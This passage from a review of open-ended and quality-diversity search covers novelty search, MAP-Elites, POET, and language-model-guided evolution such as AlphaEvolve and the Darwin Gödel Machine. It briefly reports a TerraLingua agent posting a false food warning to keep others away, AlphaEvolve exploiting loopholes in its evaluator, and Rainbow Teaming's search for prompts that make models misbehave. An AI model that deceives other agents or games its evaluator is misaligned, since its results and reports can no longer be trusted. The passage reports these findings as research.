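Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. If k is 2 and the behaviour is where a robot finishes, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1 and 2 metres away has a novelty of 1.5. One whose nearest neighbours finished 6 and 8 metres away has a novelty of 7, so it is more likely to reproduce, even if it finished further from the goal. Candidates whose novelty is above a set threshold join the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already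 found.

When novelty search is used to evolve a walking robot, the first candidates fall over, and the search rewards those that fall in a new way. Once it has found a few ways of falling, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for longer. Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for novelty leads to complexity because the number of simple behaviours is limited.

They tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small evolving neural network steered it. The goal-driven version scored each robot's fitness by how close it finished to the goal. Dead ends near the goal made this score deceptive, and in the harder maze the robot had to pass through areas that scored much worse. The novelty version used only the finishing position. A third version selected parents at random. They ran each version 40 times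 in each maze and tested up to 250,000 robots per run.

| Selection for | Medium maze solved | Average robots tested | Hard maze solved | Average robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Nothing (random) | 21 | – | 4 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting by the goal-driven score worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged walker. Over 50 runs, its best walkers travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

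Lehman and Stanley also found conditions under which novelty search fails. When they removed two outer walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-driven search in 2. Robots could now keep reaching new places without getting any better at mazes. The description of behaviour mattered as well. When they described a robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the original hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording 200 positions along the robot's route, by contrast, did not significantly worsen the results. Novelty search therefore seems to suffer more from having many useless ways to be new than from having many measurements.

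Harder mazes reduced novelty search's advantage. With the best settings tested in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 49 and 48 times on the medium and hard mazes, but only 39 and 24 times on two harder ones. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It also applies no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one, and they suggest using a conventional score to refine it.

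### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search combines the two aims by keeping the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features, called descriptors, and divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. This gives a grid of cells. The program then works as follows:

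1. Generate some random candidates, measure the performance and descriptors of each, and put it in the matching cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
3. Measure the copy and find its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

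Suppose the candidates are robot designs, performance is speed, and the descriptors are height and weight. The random designs include a short, light robot with a speed of 2, a tall one of medium weight with a speed of 3, and a heavy one of medium height with a speed of 5. First, the program mutates the heavy robot and gets another heavy robot of medium height with a speed of 4, which it discards. Next, it mutates the short, light robot and gets a tall, light one with a speed of 1. This is the slowest robot so far, but the program keeps it because its cell is empty. Finally, the program mutates this robot and gets a tall one of medium weight with a speed of 6, which replaces the robot in that cell with a speed of 3.

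| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | – | – |
| Medium height | – | – | 5 |
| Tall | 1 (new) | 6 (was 3) | – |

The fastest robot is now a child of the slowest, which a search that kept only the two or three fastest designs would have discarded. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better designs for the cells than a separate search for each cell did. Some cells may stay empty because a matching robot is physically impossible or because the search never finds one.

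Results in *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) suggest that the problem may be using one overall score rather than having goals at all. The paper's method splits the reward in a maze into one part per region and considers each part separately when selecting parents. With 16 or 64 parts, it outperformed MAP-Elites, although it did not explicitly protect diversity. But splitting the reward by region favours robots that do well in different places, much as a grid of finishing positions would, so the result is better evidence that goals can work than that variety is unnecessary.

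### What the designer still fixes

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both still depend on the designer's choices. The descriptors determine which differences count. In a grid based on height and weight, a robot with wheels and one with legs compete for the same cell if they are equally tall and heavy. The evaluator determines what counts as good within a cell, and an error in the simulator affects every cell. The encoding, which is the way a genome describes a candidate, determines which candidates are possible, so neither method can produce a wing if no genome can describe one.

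Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, concede that because of such limits, novelty search and quality-diversity search are "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching". A robot can keep finishing at slightly different points in a maze almost forever, but these variations are minor compared with the evolution of the first birds. The robot also doesn't need to become more complex to produce them, which undermines the hope that novelty alone will increase complexity. They think the missing ingredient is a supply of new problems, such as the problem of reaching high leaves, which trees created and giraffes evolved to solve.

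### POET

POET, a program that invents its own problems, was an attempt to supply that ingredient. In the experiment that Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A run begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

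- It mutates courses whose walkers are doing well. It rejects new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
- It trains each walker on its own course by evolution strategies, a method that randomly perturbs a network's weights and moves toward the perturbations that scored well.
- It tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

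One walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a mutated course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. This also made it better on flat ground. When the upright walker was transferred back to the flat course, it replaced the croucher and, with more training, scored 349, while the croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

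Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, where 230 counted as success. The walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. Wang and colleagues also raised the difficulty gradually from flat ground to the target course, which often worked at the lowest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two higher ones. POET itself solved none of the hardest class of courses without transfer.

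These courses could only have a limited range of obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacles with a small evolving network that sets the height of the ground at each point. Mutations can enlarge this network, so in principle it can produce any landscape. The paper also changed how POET measures a course's novelty. The original version compared listed features such as the width of gaps, while the enhanced version compares how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that holds one leg high wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there, but come first among tall stumps. A course counts as new if the walkers rank in a new order on it, so nobody has to specify which features matter.

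In a second round of tests, the researchers took one difficult course from each of the early, middle and late parts of five runs. They trained on these courses directly, using both evolution strategies and PPO, a gradient-based method, with about as much computing as POET had used on each course. This worked on some early courses but solved none of the late ones. Training on ground that gradually changed from flat to its final shape also fell far short of POET on the middle and late courses.

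These tests are biased in POET's favour because every target was a course that POET had already solved. A course that only direct training could solve would have been left out. In the 2019 experiment, direct training was also given only as much computing as POET used along the target's own line of descent, although POET was training up to 20 walkers at once. The tests show that a branching search can solve problems that direct training fails to solve, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target.

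POET also keeps goals, dropping only the single final one. Every walker trains towards a score on its own course. POET's success therefore supports a narrower claim than the title *Abandoning Objectives* suggests. Selecting for a goal can work well as long as the goals keep changing and solutions can move between them.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune, one of POET's senior authors, has proposed using the same approach to create general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as humans. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then somehow combine them. His alternative, an AI-generating algorithm, would learn as much of this as possible automatically. It would combine a search for network designs, a search for learning algorithms, and a process that generates environments to learn in. In 2019, Clune considered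 generating environments the least studied of the three and probably the hardest.

Clune gives two main reasons for optimism. First, learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning, as in computer vision from about 2012. Second, evolution on Earth produced human intelligence from very simple beginnings, so the general method can work. Clune thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was very uncertain.

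The third part is necessary because a fixed environment limits what an agent can learn. Programs that play Go against themselves keep meeting stronger opponents, but no amount of Go will teach them to drive or write poetry. Clune thinks this is why attempts to evolve open-ended complexity through competition have failed. But generated environments must be selected somehow, and rewarding those that make agents more intelligent would bring back the problem of the bacteria and their IQ tests. Clune accepts that aiming at a chosen task can work when the agent is already fairly close to it, but he thinks it doesn't work when the goal is very ambitious.

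Evolution on Earth is good evidence that an unintelligent process can produce intelligence, but weaker evidence that a computer could do the same. Clune concedes that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and that nobody yet knows which parts of the process can be left out. Obstacle courses for walkers are also very far from environments that would teach science or philosophy.

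### Whether the plateau only moved

POET shows a plateau and its cause unusually clearly. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers evolved up to then and that POET later solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds in the original version but rose almost steadily for all 60,000 rounds in the enhanced version. The rise slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds as the courses became harder and took longer to solve.

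The enhanced version differed in several ways, but the new encoding probably made most of the difference, because it enlarged the space of possible courses. When Wang and colleagues tested the new novelty measure and a stricter rule for transfers separately on the old courses, POET reached the same levels of difficulty and diversity as before. It needed about 82 percent more computing with the novelty measure and about 20 percent less with the transfer rule.

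Even so, Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced version to stop eventually, when it has generated everything its walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and consider the algorithm itself arguably unbounded. Stanley and colleagues discuss a related program that evolves mazes together with robots to solve them. They imagine returning after a billion years to find mazes the size of the solar system, but admit it is unclear whether this would be open-endedness in the most ambitious sense.

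These methods escaped one kind of plateau, in which a search gets stuck although its space still contains better or different solutions. They then reached another at the limits of the space the designer had provided. This weakens the view that goals caused the stall, because a search without a final goal still runs out of new things to do. The result fits better with Taylor's requirement of a practically unlimited medium, though POET shows that a search also needs a way to reach what the medium allows.

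Research from 2026 has not removed that limit. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) shares discoveries between several searches at once, but its navigation tests still use deceptive mazes and describe each robot by its final position. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues note that current methods, including quality-diversity search and searches judged by AI models, rely on a notion of "interesting" that is either hand-tuned or learned. With a learned notion, the designer doesn't have to list descriptors, but the search then depends on what the model has learned to detect.

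Quality-diversity methods have become practical tools. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, both keep archives of earlier candidates. For some purposes, a bounded search space is not a serious drawback. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for weaknesses in a program trained to play simulated football by dividing the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's position and searching each cell for situations where the program did much worse than a reference player. Rainbow Teaming uses a similar search to collect varied prompts that make language models misbehave, and it has helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

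A search of this kind can cover known types of weakness far more evenly than one that looks only for the worst failure. But it covers only the differences that its descriptors record. If two prompts exploit different flaws but fall into the same cell, the archive keeps only one of them and may lose its only example of the other flaw.

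## The view that blind mutation was the limit and language models remove it

Archives and changing goals affect which candidates survive, but the candidates in Tierra, Avida, Geb and POET came from random mutation. Some researchers think this blind mutation held artificial evolution back, because it usually breaks ordinary code and so rarely produces anything worth selecting. A language model trained on human code can propose sensible changes, so on this view the obstacle has largely gone. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about programs that improve themselves. It says earlier ones had to search vast spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, and that language models greatly reduce the number of changes worth trying.

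### Mutation by a model that has learned from code

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested the idea on a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two. They planted up to five bugs in it. Four were misnamed variables, and the fifth changed the divisor from two to three. A single mutation had to repair all the bugs. Random mutation's chance of success fell exponentially as the number of bugs grew, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five.

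The alternative was a diff model, a language model trained on the edits that programmers save on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with their notes explaining each edit. It had only 300 million weights but could repair all five bugs in one step. Its success rate fell only with the fifth bug, which was a different kind of mistake from the others.

The test favors the model, because programmers often correct misnamed variables, whereas evolution normally accumulates small changes over many rounds. But it does isolate something random mutation is very bad at, which is making several changes that are useful only together. A mutation that makes such changes at once could cross some gaps like the one that kept Avida's programs from reaching EQU without intermediate rewards.

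Lehman and colleagues then used the diff model inside MAP-Elites to design two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator called Sodarace. Each robot was a Python program that listed its parts. To mutate a robot, the search gave the model the robot's program and a short instruction, such as to make a small change, and the model wrote the edit. The search started from one mediocre handwritten robot and produced hundreds of thousands of working ones, although the model's training data contained no Sodarace robots. The researchers then trained another model on these robots, and it could design a walker for a given terrain.

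They didn't claim that better mutations would be enough for open-ended evolution, because a system's environment also limits what can arise. They suggested that agents might have to keep adding inventions to their environment in response to earlier ones.

### Using a model to judge what is interesting

A language model can also help with selection. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that an agent can keep learning trivial things forever, such as slightly different ways to arrange cutlery. The program first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and prompts it to pick out the other tasks a person would find interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the program multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

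One test of OMNI used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Suppose an agent is learning the interesting and boring tasks equally fast and making no progress on the hard ones. Without the language model's judgement, it spends 14 percent of its practice on interesting tasks. If the model classifies every task correctly, that share rises to 99.4 percent. In Crafter and two other simulated worlds, agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

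This removes some of the need for hand-written descriptors, which limit novelty search and MAP-Elites. However, the boring tasks in Crafter were repeats of the interesting ones with different numbers, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one. Recognising such repeats takes much less judgement than recognising the value of an invention unlike anything people have written about.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method by having a model write new tasks as code. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new.

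### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind applied language-model-guided evolution to mathematics in FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models.

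One of their examples is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The best possible answer has 175 lines. The user describes the problem, writes a simple starting program and supplies an evaluator, which here counts the lines and penalises forbidden loops. With invented scores, one cycle might go like this:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, favouring those with good scores. Suppose the parent adds lines at random, undoes any that create a forbidden loop, and reaches 130 lines.
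2. It assembles a prompt from the parent's code, other context from the search and the user's advice.
3. A language model proposes an edit. It might make the program remove a few lines whenever it gets stuck and try again. AlphaEvolve uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs the new program for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and scores the best arrangement it finds. Suppose that arrangement has 150 lines.
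5. Because the program works and scores well, it goes into the database, where it can become a parent. AlphaEvolve discards programs that fail.

The database also preserves variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to evolve several populations separately, and the other is to use MAP-Elites with descriptors such as program length.

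In this example, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an arrangement, instead of evolving the arrangement directly. A language model call is slow, but one call can produce a program that tests millions of arrangements using little compute for each. Each new program can also start from the best arrangement so far. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early on, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do well later.

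### What AlphaEvolve has found

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on a 1969 method in that setting. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75 percent of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources and sped up a calculation used in training Gemini enough to cut the training time by 1 percent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's mutations, so the search slightly sped up the development of its own mutation operator.

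The applications have since widened. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a 30 percent reduction in one type of DNA-sequencing error and quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error. On a problem in running electricity grids, AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14 to over 88 percent. Google's engineers now use it regularly to design AI chips. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers, and it became generally available in July 2026.

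Other developers have built open versions. ShinkaEvolve, from 2025, is designed to need fewer samples. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists its distinctive features as its method of sampling parents, its rejection of candidates that are not novel enough, and its routing of requests among several language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which outperformed ShinkaEvolve and the earlier OpenEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

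Setting up a search can take far longer than running it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide it to valid solutions. Mathematical problems often have a clear score, which may explain much of the difference.

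### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people want for other purposes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves the program that makes the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

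A run starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it. That code gives the model tools for running commands and editing files, and determines how it goes about a task. Each round has four stages:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
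3. The program tests the child on programming tasks. It starts with ten and gives more to agents that do well.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents spreads effort across the archive. In a simplified version, the program might weight each agent by dividing its score by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50 percent and has nine children then gets a weight of 5, while one that scores 30 percent and has no children gets 30.

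After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The original agent solved 20 percent. In a separate run, scores on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

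Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents did not make later changes better. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the lineage of its best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, the sort of stepping stones expected from Lehman and Stanley's argument.

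The version without an archive is a weak baseline, though, because it had to build on the latest agent even when an earlier one was better. A version that always built on the best agent so far would have been a stricter test of whether the archive's variety matters.

### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine can change an agent's code but not the process that picks parents and maintains the archive. Hyperagents, a successor from 2026, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hyperagents improved performance across different domains. It also presents a similar system for designing optimisation algorithms, in which one agent edits the algorithm and another rewrites its own instructions and the first agent's. Starting from a naive template, the system evolved algorithms that beat the best human-made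 ones on three types of optimisation problem.

Group-Evolving Agents shares experience between branches. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a discovery in one line of descent cannot help another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, instead choose two parents at a time and give each of them both parents' code changes, failed attempts and test results. They rank possible parents by

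score = performance × √novelty

An agent is novel if it solves different tasks from the agents most similar to it. Its score is its performance multiplied by the square root of its novelty, so four times the novelty only doubles the score at the same performance. An agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20 and ranks higher.

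The best agent solved 71.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent at the start, and 88.3 percent of Polyglot tasks, up from 38.2. Some of this rise must have come from the language model, because Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger one partway through each run. A fairer comparison is with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used the same models and produced a similar number of agents. That version reached 56.7 percent on SWE-bench and 68.3 percent on Polyglot, so sharing experience seems to have helped a good deal.

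### TerraLingua

In March 2026, a team from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin brought language models into a world more like Tierra or Polyworld. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid of 2,500 squares that starts with 20 agents, all controlled by the same language model. They look for food, send messages, give or steal energy, and die after at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits its personality traits with random changes. Agents can also leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit or destroy, and these texts can remain after the agents that wrote them die.

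In some runs the agents built up shared guides and divided the work. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its notes that it hoped to keep others away. In another run, some texts contained orders for every agent to report to a command hub, and others were manifestos for freedom written in response.

The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps, and used a second language model to score how new each text was compared with earlier ones in the same run.

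| Version | Average survival (steps) | Texts per agent | Highly novel texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.21% |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.19% |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 1.06% |
| Agents cannot perceive the texts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.12% |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote a lot but neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. Most texts in every version scored zero for novelty. Agents in the standard version did build on earlier work. Their longest chain of texts, each derived from the one before, averaged 175 steps, compared with 102 when food was plentiful.

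*TerraLingua* attributes the stall of earlier worlds to surroundings that held little meaning for evolution to build on. Text is a richer medium than Tierra's 32 instructions, but the agents could not use it to change the rules of their world. One highly rated text announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy, but the hub could not work because the world had no action for activating anything. Taylor criticized Polyworld's fixed list of senses and actions for the same reason. Many populations also died out early, so the runs give little evidence about whether novelty would have continued.

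### The objection that the search only recombines

The main objection is that a language model supplies what humans have already written, so the search may only rearrange it. Some of the best evidence comes from Georgiev and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve and found that it excelled at constructions already within reach of current mathematics. Nobody had found these constructions because the right combination of standard ideas took too long to work out. The researchers thought AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

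AlphaEvolve also depended heavily on what its users knew. On one geometric problem, it fell well short of the best known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible, without explaining how to reach that size. Its results then improved immediately and eventually matched that size.

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical and programming problems. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent. Some repetition is natural because common lines of code recur everywhere, but the share grew during almost every run. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score.

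The researchers also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. So on these problems, most of what the later rounds achieved was tuning, which doesn't need a language model. The best programs were typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, whereas the lineage that Lenski's group traced in Avida took 111 steps to reach EQU. A language model can do much more in one edit than a mutation can, but lineages this short involve little of the long accumulation that people hope for from open-ended evolution.

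Recombination can still produce something new. Even if every idea in the method with 48 multiplications was familiar, nobody had found it in more than fifty years. Natural evolution also mostly modifies and combines what already exists. The limit also depends on the model. On the same geometric problem, a cheaper model could not find the most elaborate constructions that a stronger one found. Georgiev and colleagues were judging the models of 2025, so their verdict may not hold for later ones. The Sodarace experiment suggests that training the model on the search's own discoveries is another way past the limit. It is a separate question whether these results need an evolutionary loop or only many attempts by a good model.

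Mutation in nature is blind too, yet life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism. Blind mutation may explain why small, short runs of artificial evolution progress so slowly, but it cannot by itself explain why they stall. Better mutations help a search find more of what its environment makes possible, but they don't add new possibilities to that environment.

### What people still fix by hand

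All of these systems leave important parts outside the search.

| System | What can change | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution through Large Models | Robot programs and, through retraining, the model | Simulator, score and types of robot to keep |
| OMNI, in Crafter | Which tasks the agent practises | List of possible tasks and instructions to the judging model |
| AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve | Candidate programs | Problem, starting program and evaluator |
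| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | Language model, tests, archive and choice of parents |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The same, using shared experience | Language models, tests and formula for choosing parents |
| Yu and colleagues' system | The algorithm and both agents' instructions | Language model, scoring and choice of parents |
| TerraLingua | Texts and inherited traits | Language model, possible actions and rules of survival |

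In most of these systems, the evaluator matters most because it decides which improvements count. AlphaEvolve has sometimes exploited loopholes in its evaluator instead of solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve together with the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, as POET's courses evolved with its walkers, so that a single benchmark would no longer define progress. They also propose letting an agent rewrite the code that trains its language model, but they left this out of their experiments because training such models takes so much computing.

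## Does the evolutionary loop add anything to the language model?

Evolutionary search may have contributed a lot to the results of AlphaEvolve and its successors, or a good language model might have produced them simply by making enough attempts. If artificial evolution stalled mainly because mutation was blind, a model that writes sensible programs may need little help from selection. But if a search has to pass through unpromising stepping stones, an archive of varied programs should still be valuable.

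### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses the same model, prompt, budget and evaluator for every method, and repeats the runs often enough to distinguish real differences between methods from chance. Getting any of these wrong can change which method performs best.

The prompt matters because it can contain part of the solution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve on the standard problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve matched its developers' published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which includes expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. The hints seem to suit ShinkaEvolve in particular, since two simpler methods did slightly worse with them than without them.

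Researchers usually compare evolution with fresh attempts by allowing each the same number of candidate programs. This favours evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs, so each attempt uses more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and a fresh attempt only 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

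A flawed evaluator can also exaggerate the benefit of evolution. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one evolutionary method scored five times as high as independent attempts, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the advantage fell to 2 percent.

It also helps to compare several methods that differ by one ingredient at a time:

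| Method | What the model sees when it writes a program |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | The task |
| Sequential sampling | The task and a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran |
| Hill climbing | The task and the best program so far |
| Population search | The task and a parent from an archive, often with other programs |

All four methods return the best program they find. If sequential sampling beats independent sampling, showing the model earlier programs helps. If hill climbing does better still, selecting those programs by score also helps. The evolutionary loop would have to beat hill climbing to provide evidence that keeping a population helps.

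### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues compared three of these methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled. They gave each method 20 dollars per problem and the same plain prompts. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve for population search and ran it for 500 to 800 generations. In sequential sampling, the model wrote programs in batches of 20 and was shown three random working programs from the previous batch, with their scores. The process started over after ten batches.

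| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
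| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. So seeing earlier programs probably helped, but selecting them by score had little detectable benefit in this experiment.

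The test was somewhat uneven. ShinkaEvolve could use three Gemini 2.5 models, two of them cheaper and weaker, while the simple methods used only the strongest. It also had only one run per problem, because the experiments were expensive. The table is therefore weak evidence that sequential sampling is better than ShinkaEvolve, but good evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large advantage at this budget.

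The pattern was similar on other tasks. Both simple methods, independent and sequential sampling, beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs each. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling beat it on only two. In designing an AI agent to answer mathematics questions, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling did about equally well. Both did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer. The tests that guided the search were small and noisy, so the search often picked designs that had scored well by luck.

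### Where evolution did better

AlphaEvolve's largest lead in the table is on the kissing number, the most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. It found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while the 20-dollar searches reached at most 438. But AlphaEvolve also had more expert guidance and an undisclosed, probably much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, did worst of all, so the gap is not good evidence that evolutionary search helps.

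A better case comes from Oved and colleagues, who compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks at equal token cost. Evolution's advantage was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28 percent. The aim in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is large. Oved and colleagues think evolution did better there because editing a good Heilbronn program keeps improving it for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit.

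Evolution's advantage also depended on the model. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, evolution beat independent sampling by 53 to 59 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by almost nothing with GPT-5 mini. These figures may understate what evolution can do, because independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks when its supply of programs ran out, while evolution was still improving.

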